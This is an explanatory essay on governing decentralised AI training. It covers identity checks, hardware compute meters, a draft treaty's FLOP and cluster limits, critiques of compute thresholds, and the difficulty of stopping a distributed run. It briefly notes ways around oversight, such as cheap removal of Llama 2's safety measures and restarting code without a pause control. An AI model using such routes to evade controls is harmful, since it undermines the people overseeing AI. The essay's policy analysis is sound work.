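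Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected, largely for billing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). In tests on cooperative systems, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But a company's records cover only its own machines, and nobody keeps equivalent records for privately owned computers.

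The table shows who could do each job in a data centre and in people's homes.

| Job | Data centre | Homes, with an operator | Homes, without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify users | Cloud company | Operator, if it asks for names | Nobody |
| Record who did what | Cloud company's billing system | Operator's database or a public blockchain | Nobody, unless a blockchain lists pseudonyms |
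| Distinguish training from other work | Cloud company's software | Operator | Hosts, if they understand the program |
| Add up the run's compute | Cloud company, for its own machines | Operator | Nobody |
| Protect the weights | Cloud company and its customer | Operator, plus participants who have copies | Every participant who has a copy |
| Cut off access | Cloud company | Operator | Each host, for one device |

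The gaps are therefore much larger without an operator. If an operator exists, the simplest policy is to give it the cloud company's jobs.

### Duties on the sponsor or operator

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would require governments to report any training run above 10²² FLOP to an international body before it began. The report would include the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. In practice, the operator would have to supply all three, and people lending their computers would have no paperwork.

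A run might have no operator, for example if somebody posts training software under a false name and disappears. A government could respond by requiring anyone who starts a large run to name an operator and keep a working way to stop it. An anonymous sponsor could ignore this rule, but a company looking for investors could not easily ignore it. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups in decentralised training had raised about $145 million in venture capital. These firms have founders, bank accounts and backers, so a rule aimed at them would reach many of the people most able to organise a large run.

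### Duties on whoever offers the model to the public

A model trained on home computers may still need a data centre once it becomes popular. Sastry and colleagues point out that serving a large, heavily used model takes thousands of AI chips. A regulator could require the company offering such a model to test it first, and cloud companies could help enforce that rule. The rule would require nothing of the people who lent their computers, and the company could not avoid testing by saying that hundreds of strangers had trained the model.

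This would do little about somebody who runs a model privately. A fraudster writing to a few thousand pensioners doesn't need the computing power of a popular chatbot. Safety measures built into a public model may not prevent this either. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed them from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200.

Kryś and colleagues support more research on making society resilient to misuse. This would help here, because a bank that stops suspicious payments protects the pensioner whichever model wrote the message. Sastry and colleagues, noting that governments often prefer to penalise people after harm occurs, would reserve controls on computing power for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. On that view, ordinary fraud is a poor reason to regulate home computers, but the risk of a model helping to cause a catastrophe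 might be a good one.

### Duties on marketplaces, weight repositories and token exchanges

Several other businesses could take over some of the cloud company's jobs. Vast.ai and Salad rent out privately owned graphics cards, Hugging Face stores weights, and token exchanges let miners turn their pay into ordinary money. Heim and colleagues wrote about cloud companies, but their reasoning also applies to these businesses.

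A rental marketplace could check the identity of anyone who rented a very large number of graphics cards. A weight repository could record who uploaded each model and remove any that tests showed to be dangerous. An exchange could identify the person cashing in a miner's tokens. The university whose technician secretly mined on its server had only a pseudonymous address, but a court could ask the exchange for the name behind it.

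These checks would require little of most owners. The man in Texas who rents out his card would notice almost nothing, since the marketplace would check the student who rented it. A volunteer who received no tokens would never deal with an exchange, but a paid miner would have to give up some anonymity.

Privacy is the main objection. *Compute Monitoring*, an article from a Harvard law journal, warns that governments could demand much more than billing records and make companies open and disclose their users' data to find out what the computers are doing. A student who rented a card to analyse medical records, for example, could have those records disclosed.

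Sastry and colleagues would limit the checks to direct buyers of large amounts of computing power and rely on information that companies already have, such as chip types and hours of use. A 2023 American executive order took this approach with foreign customers. It covered purchases large enough to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, which Sastry and colleagues estimated would cost $100 million or more. A new order revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. A threshold that high protects ordinary customers' privacy well, but it would also leave almost everyone who rents a home graphics card unchecked.

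Removing a model from a repository would not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Checking models before publication would therefore be more useful than being able to remove them later, but it would also slow down researchers sharing harmless models.

### Duties on chip makers

Chip makers are an attractive target for regulation because there are few of them. Ansari assesses 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI, including meters inside chips that count operations. In one proposed design, thousands of circuits each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip needs a valid licence to keep running. Each circuit uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

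Nobody has built a working meter suitable for regulation. The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the meters. If serious work began now, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

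A meter in a gaming card would intrude on its owner far more than an identity check at a marketplace. She might need permission to keep using a computer she had paid for, even if she had never trained a model. Sastry and colleagues warn that such remote switches also create security risks. They advise governments to exclude consumer computing from compute governance, and estimate that AI chips for data centres made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

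A meter would also count a gaming card's operations the same way whether the card was helping to train an enormous model or doing something unrelated. A limit low enough to stop the card from training would therefore stop harmless work too.

Supporters could reply that manufacturers need to put meters only in data-centre chips. This is a better proposal, though it would not govern computing power in homes. It would still reach many decentralised runs, because Covenant's miners and a good number of Pluralis's contributors used data-centre processors.

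Rules about sales have a similar limit. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan observe that export controls determine where a chip goes first but give no direct control over its resale, whereas a cloud company can keep restricting access. Neither export controls nor cloud restrictions cover someone who sells a used gaming card to a neighbour.

### Duties on hosts

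In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that the custodians of AI hardware report to their own government and an international agency how much AI computation the hardware performs. In a data centre, the custodian would be a company with staff to do the reporting.

If a government extended the reporting duty to every graphics card, the custodian would usually be the host. An architecture firm would have to report on a workstation it believed was idle, and a parent would have to report on a teenager's gaming PC. Most of these reports would be useless for identifying dangerous models, because a host can measure her own computer's work but not the size of the run. They would also give the agency a great deal of information about people's private computers.

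Hosts are the only people certain to exist in every run, but this justifies only a much lighter duty. If a regulator announced that a particular run was unlawful, hosts who knew of the announcement could reasonably be expected to stop their machines. Nobody would need to monitor them beforehand. Many hosts would miss the news, so it would help if the training software could display an official warning.

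### What the draft treaty would mean at home

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Their proposed treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence until people can develop AI safely. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

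The treaty would limit training and require chip clusters to be registered. It would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban further training of existing models, starting at 10²³ FLOP. The table applies the limits on new training to the runs described earlier.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
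| CrowdGPT, as projected | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | No approval needed |
| Pluralis-13B | 5 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Approval and monitoring |
| Consilience, as planned | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present at "the training facility" for runs that need approval, and agree in writing before work began. The treaty's international technical body could later order a pause if its monitoring found worrying abilities. Pluralis-8B had no single facility to inspect, because it used one data centre and about 60 outside machines connected at a time. A run like it would have to move into a single facility, shrink or obtain an exemption.

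The registration rule applies to any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have to put these clusters in declared facilities and monitor them. Few individuals own that much hardware. One gaming card, running continuously at the speed assumed earlier, would take more than six years just to reach 10²² FLOP. The treaty would probably not affect households that don't pool their computers with others.

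Joining a run could change that, because the draft's definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together". The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. An RTX 5090 has 32, so 40 of these cards working together would reach the limit, and a 41st would make them a cluster that must be in a declared facility. Pluralis-8B's outside machines would probably have exceeded the limit. If each had only the 24 gigabytes that Pluralis now requires, 60 machines would have 1,440.

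The drafters intend to make distributed training difficult, but they also want to avoid covering ordinary people, so they set a separate bandwidth test above the speed of home connections. However, chips count as a cluster if they meet any one of the tests, so the wording about shared workloads removes much of that protection.

The treaty would bind governments, so each country would have to decide whether the host, the participant or the operator had broken its law. It would make sense to choose the operator, because it can count the cards, while a participant who joins from home can't tell that their card is the 41st.

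Enforcement would still need some information from outside data centres. The draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of chips more powerful than one H100, but does not require them to register every sale. It would also protect whistleblowers, including participants who report an unlawful run, from dismissal and other retaliation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, accounting checks and limits on clusters' memory to support such rules.

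### Restricting research instead of watching homes

The treaty's limits would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in just over four years. Eventually, ordinary home computers could train models the drafters consider dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

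They would restrict research instead, including research on decentralised training that could allow people to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. This would move much of the burden from hosts to protocol developers. It could affect work such as *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026). Toth and Oprisa want more AI training to be possible without the largest cloud companies. Their method divides a model into blocks that learn separately, so a worker needs only a few gigabytes of graphics memory at a time. In a small text experiment, a model trained this way had a loss about 3% higher than one trained in the usual way.

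An international body would have to decide whether a method like this was a threat or just a cheaper way to train small models. Restricting it could deprive universities and poorer countries of useful technology because of a danger that might never appear. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so controlling it would intrude on far fewer people than monitoring homes would. This comparison is fair if one of the two measures is necessary, but someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or manageable has little reason to accept either.

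### The case against compute thresholds

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, opposes building lasting rules around an amount of compute. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as computing becomes cheaper. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses smaller models that have become as capable as the old large ones. He says that models with 8 billion weights matched the original GPT-4, which he estimates had 1.8 trillion, on important tests within 18 months.

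Training compute also leaves out the extra computing a model uses when it spends longer working out an answer. Ball thought that OpenAI's o1 models, which work this way, would probably have escaped SB 1047, a California bill written for the next generation of powerful models. The governor vetoed the bill, but on Ball's account it was already out of date. Identity checks at data centres have the same weakness if they apply only above a compute threshold. Ball's argument doesn't depend on training across millions of personal devices, which he considered unlikely.

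His deeper objection is that governments do not control AI by default, and that if they act as though they do, they will drive development out of sight, as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. He would rather they build institutions that can keep order when many people have AI. For a volunteer run, this would mean spending less effort on finding every graphics card and more on helping banks, hospitals and the police deal with misuse.

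Aguirre and Scher and colleagues start from the same improvements in efficiency and reach the opposite conclusion, that governments should be able to lower their thresholds. Ball is right that a threshold that keeps falling will eventually cover people nobody originally meant to regulate.

Sastry and colleagues defend thresholds for a narrower purpose, which is keeping track of the leading developers. The most capable models at any given time are likely to need the most compute, so a regulator can do this if it reviews its threshold every year. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect the companies with the largest data centres to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful technique that decentralised projects invent.

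This defence is convincing for the largest companies but doesn't help much with home computers. Decentralised runs are still far smaller than the leading companies' runs. If one of them produced a dangerous model, it would probably be because a small run could now produce an ability that once required a huge one. A regulator would then learn more from testing what the model can do than from counting the operations used to train it.

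### Whether anyone could stop a run

All these proposals assume that somebody can act once a regulator discovers a problem. Kryś and colleagues fear that this may stop being true. A model is harder to withdraw once its weights are published, but anyone who wants to run a large model for many users still needs a data centre, where the authorities can intervene. If a peer-to-peer network could both train and run the model, there might be nobody obvious to hold accountable and no obvious place to intervene.

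Kryś and colleagues do not conclude that governments should prevent decentralised training. It could stop a few companies from gaining too much power, and it might let people train models on private data without handing the data over. The researchers suggest asking how much it adds to existing risks. If decentralised models remain far behind and society can develop good defences, governments may not need to intervene.

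Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, also worries that a run would be hard to stop. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), he calls this "the most significant long-term risk" of the networks he wants to build. A few people can switch off the servers in a data centre, but to stop a run on a large network, enough contributors would have to leave at about the same time and other people would have to refuse to replace them. If the model was earning money, everyone who stayed away would lose income.

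Long suggests that in an emergency, outsiders could spend money to join a dangerous run and ruin it with bad updates, provided the network checked only some of its contributors' work. If checks were nearly perfect and took little computing, this would no longer work, and physically interrupting communications might be the only option left. Better methods for catching saboteurs could therefore make a dangerous run harder to stop. Sabotage also wouldn't affect a model that had already finished training.

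Long still thinks decentralised training would reduce risk on balance. He argues that companies race because each fears a rival will get ahead, and that they would have less reason to race if the largest models required cooperation. Smaller countries could own part of a model instead of depending on one designed abroad. Hidden flaws would be easier to find because everyone would know how developers had built the model and what data they had used. And if nobody could extract the complete weights, a criminal could not remove the safeguards from a private copy.

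The argument about racing depends on the network becoming larger than any company's data centres. Long supports this by comparing Bitcoin mining, which used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, with the 0.24 gigawatts needed for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy. But the comparison has the same weakness as Epoch AI's, because mining chips can't train language models. A decentralised network that stayed smaller than the leading companies would be one more competitor in the race.

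His case for openness is stronger, but it conflicts with his case for hiding the weights, because hiding them would keep them from safety researchers as well as criminals. The network would have to decide which risk mattered more.

Long also expects the contributors to govern the model together. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* treats how to enforce their decisions as an open research question. It is unclear who should take part, since users, engineers, safety researchers, investors and people affected by the model all have some claim. If votes were allocated by computing power, as Long's plan for ownership suggests, the pensioner would have no vote, and the contributors deciding whether to switch off a profitable model would be the people earning money from it.

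The dispute is therefore more about networks that could exist than those that do. Long's own company could shut down the Pluralis-8B run. A more decentralised successor could still be stopped if an independent safety body had the power to pause training and every node's software were set to obey. Contributors would have to trust that body not to abuse its power, and anyone with the code could start a version without the pause control.
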